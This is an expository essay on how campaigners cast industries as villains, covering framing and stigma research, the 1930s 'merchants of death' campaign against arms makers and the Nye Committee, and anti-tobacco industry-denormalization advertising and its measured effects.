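# Moral frames that cast industries as rogue: arms, tobacco, fossil fuels, social media and AI

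## What a moral frame is and how it casts an industry as the villain

A moral frame is a way of presenting an issue that identifies a wrong, who did it, who suffers and what should be done. A villain frame is a moral frame that blames a particular person, government, company or industry. Campaigners used villain frames against arms makers in the 1930s, later against tobacco, fossil fuel and social media companies, and most recently against the companies that build advanced AI. Their goal is usually delegitimization, in which an industry loses its standing as a normal, acceptable business. The industry and its allies respond with a counter-narrative, a story meant to restore that standing.

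Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Some people call this work dangerous because it may lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. They fear humanity could not control such AI and might not survive it.

### The four functions of a frame

Accounts of framing usually start with *Framing* (1993), a short article by the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something, he wrote, is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable). He gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, judge that cause morally and suggest a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned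 the rebels for atheistic aggression and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

This invented sentence about a cigarette maker performs all four functions: "The company knew its cigarettes caused cancer, hid this from smokers, and should pay for their treatment." The problem is cancer among smokers, and the cause is a company that sold the cigarettes and kept quiet. The verbs "knew" and "hid" express the moral judgment without a word like "wicked", and the last clause gives the remedy. Few sentences perform all four functions, and many perform none, as Entman noted. A frame may also lack one or more of them. "Smoking causes cancer", for example, contains a problem and a cause but no wrongdoing.

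A frame's omissions also matter. The sentence about the company leaves out the smoker's own choice, the taxes on each packet and the farmers who grow the leaf, and a defender of the company would probably begin with those. To show the power of such selection, Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble. When the same program was described as letting 400 people die, 22 percent chose it. The wording alone had a large effect, but the disease was hypothetical and nobody was to blame for it. People who have smoked for thirty years, or who work for the company, bring their own ideas to the sentence about the company, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does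 not show that it has influenced anyone.

### Why injustice needs someone to blame

Entman's functions apply to a dry policy brief as well as an angry speech. In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) examined three components of the political thinking that supports protest: injustice, agency and identity. Injustice is moral indignation, which Gamson called "hot cognition", a psychologists' term for a judgment that comes with strong emotion. Agency is the belief that "we" can change things by acting together. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually in opposition to a "they" with other interests or values.

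An injustice frame needs a concrete target. People may think it unfair when rain spoils their parade, but they cannot stay indignant at the weather. In *Constructing Social Protest*, Gamson (1995) allowed that the target may be a corporation, and that selfishness, greed or indifference may be enough to make people angry, even without malice. Campaigners can also grant that competitors and shareholders constrain a company, as long as the company plays some part in causing or prolonging the harm.

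Anyone who wants to prevent this anger can therefore try to remove the actor from the story by blaming "the system", "society" or "human nature". If that fails, they can accept that someone is at fault and blame someone or something else. Gamson's example is American media discourse on the declining steel industry, which put the blame on Japanese competitors and on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's movement for costly safety rules, but not on the steel companies' own decisions to disinvest.

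Concrete targets also carry a risk for campaigners, because people can get angry at the wrong target. News stories tend to follow individual characters, and in a familiar plot, reporters expose a few "rotten apples" whom the system then removes. Gamson thought that this quickly soothes the indignation the story has aroused. That would benefit the rest of the accused industry.

Gamson once claimed that all frames for collective action are injustice frames. The sociologists Benford and Snow found little support for this in the research they reviewed for *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), and they doubted that religious or self-help movements need an injustice frame. But they found injustice frames in almost all movements for political or economic change, which include campaigns against industries.

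Companies also make good villains because people see them as able to have intentions but unable to feel pain. Rai and Diermeier (2015) found this across four experiments in *Corporations are Cyborgs*. People who saw companies this way felt anger at them as villains but no sympathy for them as victims. This should hold best when the public can see a company as a single actor with a will of its own. Knight and Goldstein argue in *Ambiguous Actorhood* that many firms today are so fragmented and opaque that they partly escape damage to their reputation.

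### Why some frames resonate

Resonance is the degree to which an audience finds a frame believable, relevant to its life and in line with its values. Benford and Snow say it depends on how credible the frame is and how salient it is to the people a movement hopes to win over. Four of their conditions for resonance matter most in campaigns against industries.

- Credible evidence. The audience must be able to point to something in the world that looks like proof. It need not be sound: members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft behind a comet would carry them to heaven. The general public was never going to accept that evidence, which is one reason why some movements stay small.
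- A credible speaker. The campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s put former members of the defense establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, on its platforms. A retired tobacco chemist would do the same for the sentence about the cigarette maker.
- Fit with daily experience. Under state socialism Czech women had carried paid jobs, which the party imposed on them, on top of the housework. When feminists spoke of equality in the 1990s, many of these women associated the word with exhaustion.
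- Fit with held values. People rank their values, and a frame should do better the higher the value it appeals to. It also helps if the frame matches the stories that a culture already tells about itself.

The review adds that campaigners should not contradict themselves in what they say or do. In 2000, most of these conditions were hypotheses supported largely by case studies. Researchers had seldom examined frames that failed. This invites circular reasoning, because it is easy to look back at a successful campaign and conclude that its frame fitted the culture.

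*What Strikes the Responsive Chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) offers a more direct test, using surveys from 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Ketelaars and two colleagues broke the organizers' leaflets into 583 claims. Coders checked how many of about 5,500 protesters repeated each claim when explaining, in their own words, why they had come, who or what was to blame and what should be done. On average, 13 percent of protesters repeated a claim that related to daily life, compared with 7 percent for a more abstract or technical claim. The differences were larger for claims about blame. About 35 percent repeated a claim that blamed a specific person or organization, 22 percent one that blamed a general actor such as "banks", and 13 percent one that blamed an abstract cause such as privatization.

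Gamson's argument predicts this ordering. But the ordering comes from people who were already protesting, so it is weak evidence about the bystanders a campaign against an industry has to persuade. Many of the specific targets were also governments and parties, which protesters could easily think of without a leaflet. A campaign's subject also limits how much its claims can touch daily life. About 61 percent of the claims in anti-austerity leaflets did so, compared with only 18 percent in environmental leaflets.

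### Product, user, firm or industry

In Ketelaars's coding, "banks" and "the financial sector" count as general actors, so an industry falls between a named company and an abstraction like capitalism. By that measure it is a harder target than a single firm. Campaigners who accuse an industry pass over other places to put the blame, and where they put it affects what they can plausibly ask for. The research that Benford and Snow reviewed suggests that a movement's diagnosis narrows the range of remedies that seem reasonable. With cigarettes, the choices look roughly like this:

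| Who or what is to blame | What a campaigner might say | Remedy that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product | Cigarettes cause cancer | Warning labels, a safer cigarette |
| The user | Smokers ignore the risk | Advice and help to quit |
| A single firm | This company hid its research | A lawsuit, a fine, new managers |
| The whole industry | Cigarette companies live off addiction | Rules for every company, refusal to invest in any of them |

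A frame that blames the product has no wrongdoer, and one that blames the user makes the customer the wrongdoer. Moving from blaming one firm to blaming the industry is harder than it looks in the table. Proof that one company hid its research is consistent with the rotten-apple story, in which the other companies are honest. To accuse them all, campaigners have to show either that the others did the same or that the wrongdoing is part of how the industry ordinarily makes money.

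### How stigma attaches to a category of firms

If an audience accepts that the wrong belongs to the business itself, the industry becomes stigmatized. Stigma is a mark of moral disapproval attached to a whole category of firms, whatever any single firm has done. The sociologist Erving Goffman developed the idea in 1963 for individuals, whom others come to see as tainted and no longer as whole and ordinary people. Management scholars have since applied it to organizations. *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism* (Ferns, Lambert and Günther, 2021) describes how stakeholders stop seeing a firm in a stigmatized category as unique and define it by the attributes of the category. A tobacco company may treat its staff well and publish honest accounts, but stakeholders still define it by its industry.

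Aranda, Vaara and colleagues (2025), in *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions*, use a distinction between event stigma and core stigma. Event stigma is temporary and follows a single occurrence, such as a bankruptcy. Core stigma is lasting and comes from routine activities that an organization needs in order to exist. An industry's stigma is core stigma rather than the disgrace that follows a scandal, so no single firm can end it by dismissing its managers.

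Stigma forms when people link firms to a discrediting label or to a category that already has a bad name, and campaigners often make the link deliberately, for instance by analogy. The process can take decades. Aranda and colleagues analyzed 11,007 articles on tobacco in five leading newspapers from 1980 to 2016 and found three phases. Tobacco's opponents first established that smoking did harm, then assigned responsibility for it, and then worked to create new norms. The companies resisted at each stage, and even in this extreme case the stigma remained partial and contested. Newspapers are only one place where people form such judgments, and the researchers caution that one industry is not enough to support a general theory.

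Stigma depends on who is judging. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) center their overview, *Organizational Stigma*, on this point. A pension fund and a group of parents, for example, may disagree about whether the same company is tainted. Stigma also varies from firm to firm. Vergne (2012) found that firms in the global arms industry drew less disapproval if they also belonged to other categories, because those categories diluted attention to the stigma. If the same is true of AI, Google, which most people know for its search engine, may be more sheltered than a company that makes only AI models. A firm can also give up the stigmatized activity. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power between 1970 and 2000, tries to predict when firms will do so and when they will settle for milder measures such as managing their image.

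### Five questions for every case

Asking the same five questions about each accusation makes it easier to compare accusations across industries. The answers for the sentence about the cigarette maker are short.

1. Who is the villain? One company. The sentence does not accuse its competitors, the cigarette as such or the people who smoke.
2. Who is the victim? Smokers who did not know about the cancer. Someone who took up smoking after reading the warnings fits the part badly.
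3. What is the charge? Deception.
4. What proof does the accuser offer? None so far. Medical studies could show that cigarettes cause cancer, but "knew" and "hid" call for documents or witnesses from inside the company.
5. What remedy follows? Payment for treatment, which would leave the company free to go on selling cigarettes.

Small changes to the sentence produce other charges. If the company sold its cigarettes to fourteen-year-olds, the charge is harm to children, and it hardly matters whether the company was honest with them. If the smoke drifts across an aircraft cabin, the charge is imposed risk, a chance of harm that one party creates for others without their agreement. Aranda and colleagues recount that flight attendants in the United States complained of this in the 1980s. Their case was awkward for the industry because the argument that smokers choose to smoke does not apply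 to people who don't smoke. The remaining charge, theft, has no obvious cigarette version, but artists and writers now bring it against AI companies.

Each charge also needs its own kind of proof. Proving deception requires showing what managers knew and when. A charge of theft depends on who owned the material and whether the taker had permission. Harm to children requires evidence that the product reached them and injured them. The proof of an imposed risk is a probability, which researchers could estimate for second-hand smoke by counting illnesses and deaths. In 1990 the statistician Stanton Glantz put the added risk of fatal heart disease for nonsmokers who lived with smokers at 20 to 30 percent. When the harm has not happened yet, there are no cases to count, so accusers have to rely on arguments, forecasts and the standing of the people who make them.

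## Arms makers as "merchants of death" in the 1930s

In the 1930s many Americans came to believe that arms makers and bankers had pushed their country into the First World War for profit. Campaigners called these companies "merchants of death", and in 1934 the Senate began investigating them. Because the war had already happened, the accusers had to show that the companies had helped to cause it, rather than rely on forecasts of harm. The Senate gave its investigators the power to look for proof in the companies' own files.

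### How the charge arose

More than 53,000 Americans died in battle after the United States joined the First World War in 1917, according to *Merchants of Death*, a short account by the U.S. Senate's historical office. By the early 1930s many people could not say what these deaths had achieved, though what the suppliers had earned was much clearer. The chemical company Du Pont made about $6 million a year before the war and $58 million a year during it, according to figures that the historian Tooley quotes in *Merchants of Death Revisited*.

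The accusation dated back to American entry into the First World War. On the eve of the vote in Congress, Senator George Norris of Nebraska complained that "we are about to put the dollar sign upon the American flag". In Britain the arms trade returned to the news in 1933. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) suggests that the likely reasons were a war between Bolivia and Paraguay and Germany's withdrawal from the Disarmament Conference. The Labour Party argued in Parliament for a ban on the private manufacture of arms. In the United States, Fortune's *Arms and the Men* (1934) gave business readers unflattering portraits of European arms dynasties such as the Krupps. When the Senate hearings began, Time's *Men of Arms* called American arms makers "very small fry" compared with the Europeans.

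### What the 1934 book argued

The name "merchants of death" spread through a bestseller by a university teacher and a journalist. *The Merchants of Death* (Engelbrecht and Hanighen, 1934) told the history of the big arms companies, which sold to both sides in the same war, posed as patriots at home and planted war scares in the press.

Their account of American entry starts with the Allied blockade of Germany, so that in practice the neutral United States supplied only the Allies. American munitions exports rose from $40 million in 1914 to $1.29 billion in 1916. Whenever there was talk of peace, munitions stocks fell by 5 to 40 percent. Wall Street had bet on an Allied victory and feared a stalemate. These facts are good evidence of a motive, but much weaker evidence that anyone with that motive changed President Woodrow Wilson's mind.

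Engelbrecht and Hanighen did not blame American entry into the First World War on arms makers alone. "The arms industry did not create the war system", they wrote; the war system had created the industry. They traced the trouble to nationalism and militarism, and pointed out that constitutions give governments the power to make war. In *Traders in War*, a review in the British weekly The Spectator, Burns (1934) approved of this reasoning and added that arms traders would disappear in a world that settled its disputes in court. Engelbrecht and Hanighen still called the arms maker "one of the most dangerous factors in world affairs".

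*Merchants of Death* places the deeper blame for war on "the prevailing temper of peoples". But by the 1960s, Tooley writes, professors who had not read the book were describing it as a theory that munitions makers alone had caused the war. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*, still tells students that its authors accused arms makers and bankers of manipulating the country into war. Gamson's work on injustice suggests that the simpler version won out because it is easier to get angry at a company like Du Pont than at the temper of whole peoples.

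### The Nye Committee

Dorothy Detzer, a pacifist and the executive secretary of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, had lobbied for years for a Senate investigation of the arms industry. The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death* (2021) describes how she and Senator George Norris went through a list of all 96 senators, crossing off names until only Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, was left. In April 1934 Nye tried to amend a shipbuilding bill to cap the profit on each warship at 8 percent of its cost. The Senate gave him an investigating committee in order to get him to drop the amendment.

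Between September 1934 and February 1936 the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont. Nye, its chairman, had promised in advance to show that war was "a matter of profit for the few". *Arming All Sides* calls the hearings a show trial. But the committee's written findings were more careful than Nye's statements, and much of its work dealt with matters other than American entry into the First World War in 1917. The historian Shorten writes in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that it concentrated on the industry's part in South American wars and in the rearming of Germany.

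The accusation had several parts, and the proof for them was uneven. This is how they fared, going by the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) and a summary by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center:

| Accusation | What the committee found |
| --- | --- |
| Arms makers profited greatly from the First World War | Ample evidence |
| They bribed foreign officials | Almost every American company it investigated had at times paid what amounted to bribes |
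| They worked against disarmament | Some companies had opposed almost every proposal, and none had supported one |
| They stirred up fear to sell weapons | Some companies had occasionally done so |
| They conspired to bring the United States into the war | Little evidence |

The most damaging details came from the companies' letters. Someone in the trade complained that "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". A Boeing agent in China sold ten planes to the government in Canton and reported that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the rival government in Nanking. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story raising fears of war with Japan, although the paper that first ran it had already discredited its source.

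The Nye Committee also recorded facts in the companies' favor. Agents in the field had paid the bribes, often to keep up with foreign competitors, and some company heads apparently did not know about them. The committee found that the War Department encouraged arms sales abroad so that the manufacturers would still be in business when the next war came.

All seven committee members agreed that the evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers". This conceded little, since a company can share the blame for a war without being its only cause. But the more specific claim about 1917 also went unproven. The American Conservative reports that the committee found no sign that munitions makers had more lobbyists or influence in Washington at the time than other special interests. In 1914 the country had hardly any arms industry.

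### The end of the investigation and the Neutrality Acts

Early in 1936 Nye accused former president Wilson, who had died almost twelve years earlier, of hiding the Allies' secret treaties from Congress. Attacking Du Pont had done the Democrats little harm, but Wilson was a Democrat, and his party held two thirds of the Senate. Carter Glass of Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, pounded a desk until his knuckles bled. Two Democrats on Nye's committee threatened to resign, and the Senate cut off the committee's funding. The American Conservative says Roosevelt's administration saw Nye's popularity as a threat in that year's election.

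By then Nye had also softened the charge. He said it would not be fair to claim that the Morgan bank had taken the country to war to save its investment. Instead, he said the bankers had been at the "heart and center of a system" that made war inevitable. This is close to blaming "the system", which Gamson thought takes the anger out of an accusation.

A majority of the committee wanted the government to own the plants that made warships, guns, shells and armor, according to an April 1936 news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The minority accepted the findings but preferred strict control of private companies. Congress did not nationalize the industry but passed the Neutrality Acts, which restricted trade with countries at war. The first, from August 1935, banned arms sales to every side in a war, although Roosevelt had wanted to choose which side to punish. The second, from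 February 1936, also banned loans to countries at war, according to Spartacus Educational's *1935-1936 Neutrality Acts*. The Senate's historians say the committee inspired three such acts in all.

These laws closely followed the villain frame. The arms embargo restricted munitions makers and the loan ban restricted bankers, while trade in oil and trucks stayed legal. Yet by Engelbrecht and Hanighen's own figures, munitions made up only about a sixth of the goods America exported between the outbreak of war and early 1917. The rest included wheat, cotton, copper and mules. Few people called farmers and miners merchants of death, though they had also profited from sales to the Allies.

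It is unclear how much of this policy the committee caused. Some 94,000 farmers signed a petition against more armaments in 1934, so Congress might have passed some kind of neutrality law without the hearings.

### Support from left and right

By the mid-1930s the American Federation of Labor, the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the farmers of the National Grange and the Hearst newspapers all accepted some version of the charge, for different reasons. The left saw it as evidence of what big business would do for money, and as a case for public ownership and heavy taxes on war profits. Nye proposed taxing higher incomes at 98 percent in wartime. Pacifists such as Detzer wanted an argument against rearmament. Nationalists on the right wanted to stay out of Europe's quarrels, and they disliked that the Morgan bank had acted as Britain's purchasing agent while the United States was neutral. Nye, who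 opposed monopolies and put America first, shared the views of both the left and the nationalists.

In *War Is a Racket* (1935), Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general, compared the cost of a war with Japan to the value of the American interests it would protect. He put American trade with China at about $90 million a year and American investments in the Philippines at less than $200 million. The war, he wrote, might cost tens of billions of dollars and take hundreds of thousands of lives, while a few industries would collect the profits.

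Even the Wall Street Journal defended the committee in 1934 and condemned a "vicious system" that rewarded businessmen for spreading bad blood between neighboring countries, according to Phenomenal World's *Arms Markets* (2026). Some on the right have since claimed the phrase "merchants of death" as their own. Frank Hanighen, who co-wrote the book *Merchants of Death*, later founded the conservative weekly Human Events, and Mises Daily's *Iron Man and the Merchants of Death* cites this to argue that the phrase began as a conservative protest against the union of big corporations and big government. Hanighen's later career is weak evidence for that claim, since many unions and pacifists used the same language.

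Both the right and the left still use the "merchants of death" frame, much as the populist right and the progressive left both criticize AI companies. The American Conservative ended its history of the subject with a Republican candidate eager to chair a new Nye Committee. On the left, Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) also calls for a new congressional investigation.

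### Public belief and the next war

The committee's failure to prove a conspiracy did little to change people's minds. In January 1937, a Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans regretted taking part in the First World War, and 82 percent wanted to ban private companies from selling munitions. Fewer Americans blamed selfish interests for the country's entry into the war than regretted it or supported the ban. In October 1939, 68 percent still called American participation a mistake, but only 34 percent said that the country had been a victim of "propaganda and selfish interests".

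The companies took the hostility seriously. In May 1934, before the hearings began, Du Pont broke off talks with European gunpowder producers because a formal agreement would expose them to the charge of fomenting wars. In a 1940 Fortune poll, 59 percent of businessmen were hesitant to enter the defense industry. During the Second World War, General Motors volunteered large price cuts to the government to protect itself from later accusations of profiteering.

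At the hearings, Pierre du Pont sensibly replied that no industry can live on war, because wars end suddenly and leave companies with factories they cannot use. Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel argued that companies needed the profit incentive in wartime as much as in peacetime. This argument was awkward coming from him, because he had received almost $3 million in bonuses in 1917 and 1918. There is no sign in the polls that such arguments persuaded the public.

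Having an enemy to fight helped the arms industry more than its own arguments did. Congress lifted the arms embargo in November 1939, two months after Germany invaded Poland. Tooley writes that people largely forgot the earlier criticism once the United States was fighting. Harry Truman, who had supported Nye's investigation as a new senator, now called it "pure demagoguery", and Nye lost his seat in 1944. The Cold War then created the permanent market that du Pont had thought impossible. Military contracts made up less than 1 percent of sales at Du Pont and at Bethlehem Steel in the 1930s, while arms made up 94 percent of Raytheon's revenue in 2017. Americans who were afraid put up with a far larger arms industry than the one they had turned against when they felt safe. AI companies that point to rivalry with China are appealing to the same kind of fear.

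There was probably another reason besides the threat. During the war, Congress let officials renegotiate contracts that had turned out too profitable, which removed part of the grievance.

Vergne's *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (2012), a mixed-methods study covering 1996 to 2007, found that arms makers that also belonged to other categories drew less disapproval, but also less praise. The effect varied with how prominent each category was in people's minds, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed that prominence. A company can use this effect by changing the industries it works in or the customers it sells to.

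Du Pont does not fit this theory easily. Weapons were a tiny part of its business in 1934, yet it was cast as one of the main villains. Perhaps its famous war profits and the hearings made munitions so prominent that people overlooked its other products. That would fit Vergne's finding about prominence, but one company from another period is not enough evidence to be sure.

Phenomenal World raises a different objection to the frame and to public ownership as a remedy. It argues that states shape the arms market as both customers and owners. Russia's arms industry is almost entirely state-owned, yet it still exports weapons and pursues profit. This argument is close to what Engelbrecht and Hanighen wrote about the war system in 1934.

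### From weapons to cigarettes

By the 1980s the name "merchants of death" had passed to the tobacco industry. Larry White's *Merchants of Death: The American Tobacco Industry* (1988) had a foreword by Surgeon General C. Everett Koop. *Tobacco on Trial* (Jackson, 1988) describes how White followed lawsuits by smokers such as Rose Cipollone. White attributed about 350,000 American deaths a year to smoking, according to Publishers Weekly's *Merchants of Death*.

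The accusation against tobacco companies was easier to prove in one respect, because cigarettes harmed the people who smoked them, while Nye had needed to connect the arms makers to Wilson and Congress's decision to enter World War I. But tobacco companies also had more to lose by giving up their product. Du Pont could have stopped making weapons in the 1930s with little loss, whereas the cigarette companies earned far more from tobacco than from their other products. William Kloepfer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, told White that there was no chance they would stop making cigarettes because of the controversy.

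## Tobacco companies as deceivers of their customers

Campaigners who called cigarette makers merchants of death accused them of selling a product that killed people. In 1990, public health officials in California began running television advertisements that accused the companies of lying to their customers. Tobacco-control workers call this strategy industry denormalization, which means telling the public about the industry's conduct, as distinct from the harm of smoking. Because the campaigns ran at different strengths in different places and years, researchers could estimate their effect on behavior. Nobody could do this for the campaign against arms makers.

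### Why the charge moved from harm to deception

By 1990 the dangers of smoking were well known. The newspaper advertisement that launched California's campaign acknowledged that the bad news about cigarettes had become "no news". Companies could also easily respond to health warnings by saying that adults who know the risks choose to smoke. Saying only that cigarettes kill doesn't rebut this, because the companies can concede the harm and still hold the smoker responsible for it.

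Campaigners who accuse tobacco companies of deception can agree that smokers chose to smoke and still blame the companies. A customer's choice excuses the seller only if the customer knew what was on offer, and a company that called the science unsettled took away some of that knowledge. Denying that nicotine is addictive made this worse, because people who think they can stop whenever they like believe they are taking a smaller risk than they are. Many smokers also started in their teens, when advertising with characters such as the cartoon Joe Camel could reach them.

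The argument works less well for people who started smoking recently, because American cigarette packets have carried warnings since 1966. It has also not persuaded everyone to stop blaming smokers. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites a British survey in which 88 percent of people held smokers responsible for smoking-related health problems and 55 percent held tobacco companies responsible.

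Most of the proof that tobacco companies deceived their customers emerged after they had been accused of it. In lawsuits in the 1990s, courts made the companies hand over internal documents, which showed that they had misled smokers about the health effects of smoking and encouraged children to start. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major American companies had deceived the public for decades. The Nye Committee never found comparable proof that arms makers had conspired to bring the United States into the First World War.

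### California after Proposition 99

In 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and set aside a fifth of the money for programs to reduce smoking. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020), the state hired a Los Angeles advertising agency whose head, Paul Keye, had not planned to mention cigarette companies. But whatever topic the agency looked into, Keye found the companies "making their quaint, nonsensical, fraudulent arguments". The first advertisement aired on April 10, 1990. In it, a tobacco executive in a smoke-filled boardroom explains that 2,000 Americans stop smoking every day and another 1,110 die, so the business needs 3,000 "fresh new volunteers" a day.

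The satirical boardroom scene showed a motive for lying but did not prove that the industry had lied. A 1994 advertisement came closer to proof by using news footage of tobacco executives telling Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue for defamation. The state at first defended the advertisement but later took it off the air.

The industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, had considered suing over the campaign in 1990, but its lawyers saw no realistic chance of winning. It also decided not to answer the advertisements on television, because that might make the industry the subject of the controversy. Instead, the companies planned to encourage hospitals, clinics and other groups to compete for the campaign's money, while staying out of sight themselves.

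They had an ally in Pete Wilson, who became governor in 1991 and tried to suspend the campaign a year later. A judge ruled that he could not take the money for other purposes. In the summer of 1996, Wilson's administration banned four terms from the state's advertisements: "tobacco industry", "profit", "nicotine addiction" and "lies". These terms name the culprit, its motive, the injury and the wrong, which make up most of a villain frame. Without them, the state could still warn people about smoking but could hardly blame anyone for it. One of Wilson's cabinet members argued that it was offensive for government to call a private industry a liar at taxpayers' expense. The following year, public pressure from health groups got "tobacco industry" back into the scripts.

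The share of California adults who smoked fell from 26 percent in 1984 to 14 percent in 2005, according to CancerNetwork's *California Campaign Slams Smoking; Lung Ca Rates Fall*. It is hard to know how much of this drop came from blaming the industry, because the state also raised the cigarette tax, restricted smoking in workplaces and paid for local programs during that period. One analysis attributes 15,000 additional deaths from heart disease to the weakening of the program between 1994 and 1998. But the campaign became both smaller and milder in those years, so the analysis cannot show which change mattered.

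### Florida and the vilification clause

Florida sued the industry in 1995 to recover the cost of treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The suit also avoided the personal-choice defense, because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker. The companies settled in August 1997 for $11.3 billion over 25 years, plus $200 million for a two-year program against underage smoking. They had learned from California, and the settlement included a "vilification clause" barring the program from using any of its money against tobacco companies.

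The advertising agency that Florida hired asked teenagers what would persuade them, and they said they wanted facts, not manipulation. The agency named the campaign "truth" and gave it the slogan "Their brand is lies. Our brand is Truth", without saying who "they" were. In some advertisements, callers asked industry spokespeople embarrassing questions over the telephone. Teenagers who might have smoked to defy their parents could defy cigarette companies instead. In Gamson's terms, the campaign gave them a sense of agency and identity as well as of injustice. The clause in Florida's settlement lapsed in September 1998, five months into the campaign, because Texas had settled without one and Florida was entitled to equally good terms.

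Hicks reports in *The strategy behind Florida's "truth" campaign* that between 1998 and 2000 the share of middle school students who had recently used tobacco fell from 18.5 to 11.1 percent, and the share of high school students from 27.4 to 22.6 percent. Hicks, whose agency made the advertisements, acknowledged that it was hard to say which part of the program deserved the credit.

Telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds allow a better test, because researchers asked the same questions in Florida and in states without a large campaign. After a year, 93 percent of Florida's teenagers could describe at least one recent advertisement, and their opinion of tobacco companies had worsened relative to that of teenagers elsewhere. Among those under 16, smoking fell in Florida and rose in the comparison states. Smoking among older teenagers did not change significantly in either place. National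 trends cannot explain the difference, since they would have affected Florida and the comparison states alike. Florida's new school lessons and its enforcement of the age limit might explain part of it.

The program's budget fell from $70.5 million to $38.7 million in 1999, under Governor Jeb Bush. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six surveys from the campaign years with two later ones. Youth smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 and over. That could mean the campaign's effect had worn off, although much else could have changed in five years.

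### The national "truth" campaign

In November 1998 the companies settled with the 46 states that had not yet reached their own agreements. The settlement created the American Legacy Foundation and set aside $1.45 billion over five years for public education. A new clause barred any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a company. Despite this clause, the foundation adopted Florida's idea and launched a national "truth" campaign in February 2000. In its best-known commercial, young people piled up 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American tobacco killed that day.

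The tobacco company Lorillard took the foundation to court over another advertisement, about urea in cigarettes. Lorillard did not deny adding urea, but objected to the implication that it "puts the equivalent of dog urine in cigarettes". A Delaware judge ruled for the foundation in 2005, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. The dispute shows how a campaign can choose a true fact because of what it will make people imagine. The campaign's supporters likewise complain that cigarette advertising makes statements that are accurate but misleading.

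### The effect on youth smoking

The best-known estimate of the campaign's effect comes from *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005). The study used annual surveys of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1997 through 2002. The commercials ran more often in some television markets than in others, and smoking fell faster where students had more chances to see them.

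Smoking among these students fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. In the researchers' statistical model, which took account of cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control and local incomes, the 2002 rate would have been 19.6 percent without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounts for 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, or about 22 percent of the decline, which is roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

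A second study, *The Influence of the National truth® Campaign on Smoking Initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), followed 8,904 people, aged 12 to 17 at the start, through yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004. The risk of starting to smoke was 20 percent lower for every 100 times the average young person in a market could have seen the campaign's commercials. The researchers estimated that the campaign had stopped about 450,000 young people from trying cigarettes by 2004.

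The commercials were not randomly assigned to television markets, and markets with more advertising may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, so neither study proves that the commercials caused the decline. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department website that reviewed both studies, rates the campaign "promising" and advises some caution. Still, two different data sets gave similar results, and the estimated effect was small in the first months and grew as the campaign went on. The campaign probably prevented some smoking, though the exact numbers are much less certain.

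The researchers were also not entirely independent. The conference version of the first study, *Evidence of a dose-response relationship* (Healton, Farrelly and colleagues), lists Cheryl Healton as president of the foundation that ran the campaign. The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, still publishes favorable figures. In *truth® campaign successful in saving lives and preventing youth smoking* (2017), it credited the campaign with keeping more than 300,000 young people from becoming smokers in 2015 and 2016.

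Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no such effect. They estimated how much antismoking advertising had reached high school seniors at 18, then checked one or two years later whether the students had begun to smoke. Among the 7,502 who had never smoked, those from markets with more advertising were just as likely to start as the others. The researchers suggest that the effect may fade, that commercials for younger teenagers may not work on 19-year-olds, and that television ratings miss what young people watch online.

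The way Colston and colleagues chose their sample could also hide an effect. If the campaign stopped some vulnerable 15-year-olds from smoking, three years later they would count as never having smoked. Some might then start, which would make heavily exposed markets look worse. The study also combined "truth" with state advertisements, many of which were not about the industry. It is better evidence against a lasting effect than against the earlier estimates for younger teenagers.

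### Whether the blame made the difference

The "truth" campaign may have succeeded partly for reasons other than blaming the industry, since it also had a large budget, professional commercials and a style that teenagers liked. To find out whether the blame mattered, researchers need to compare messages that blame the industry with other messages.

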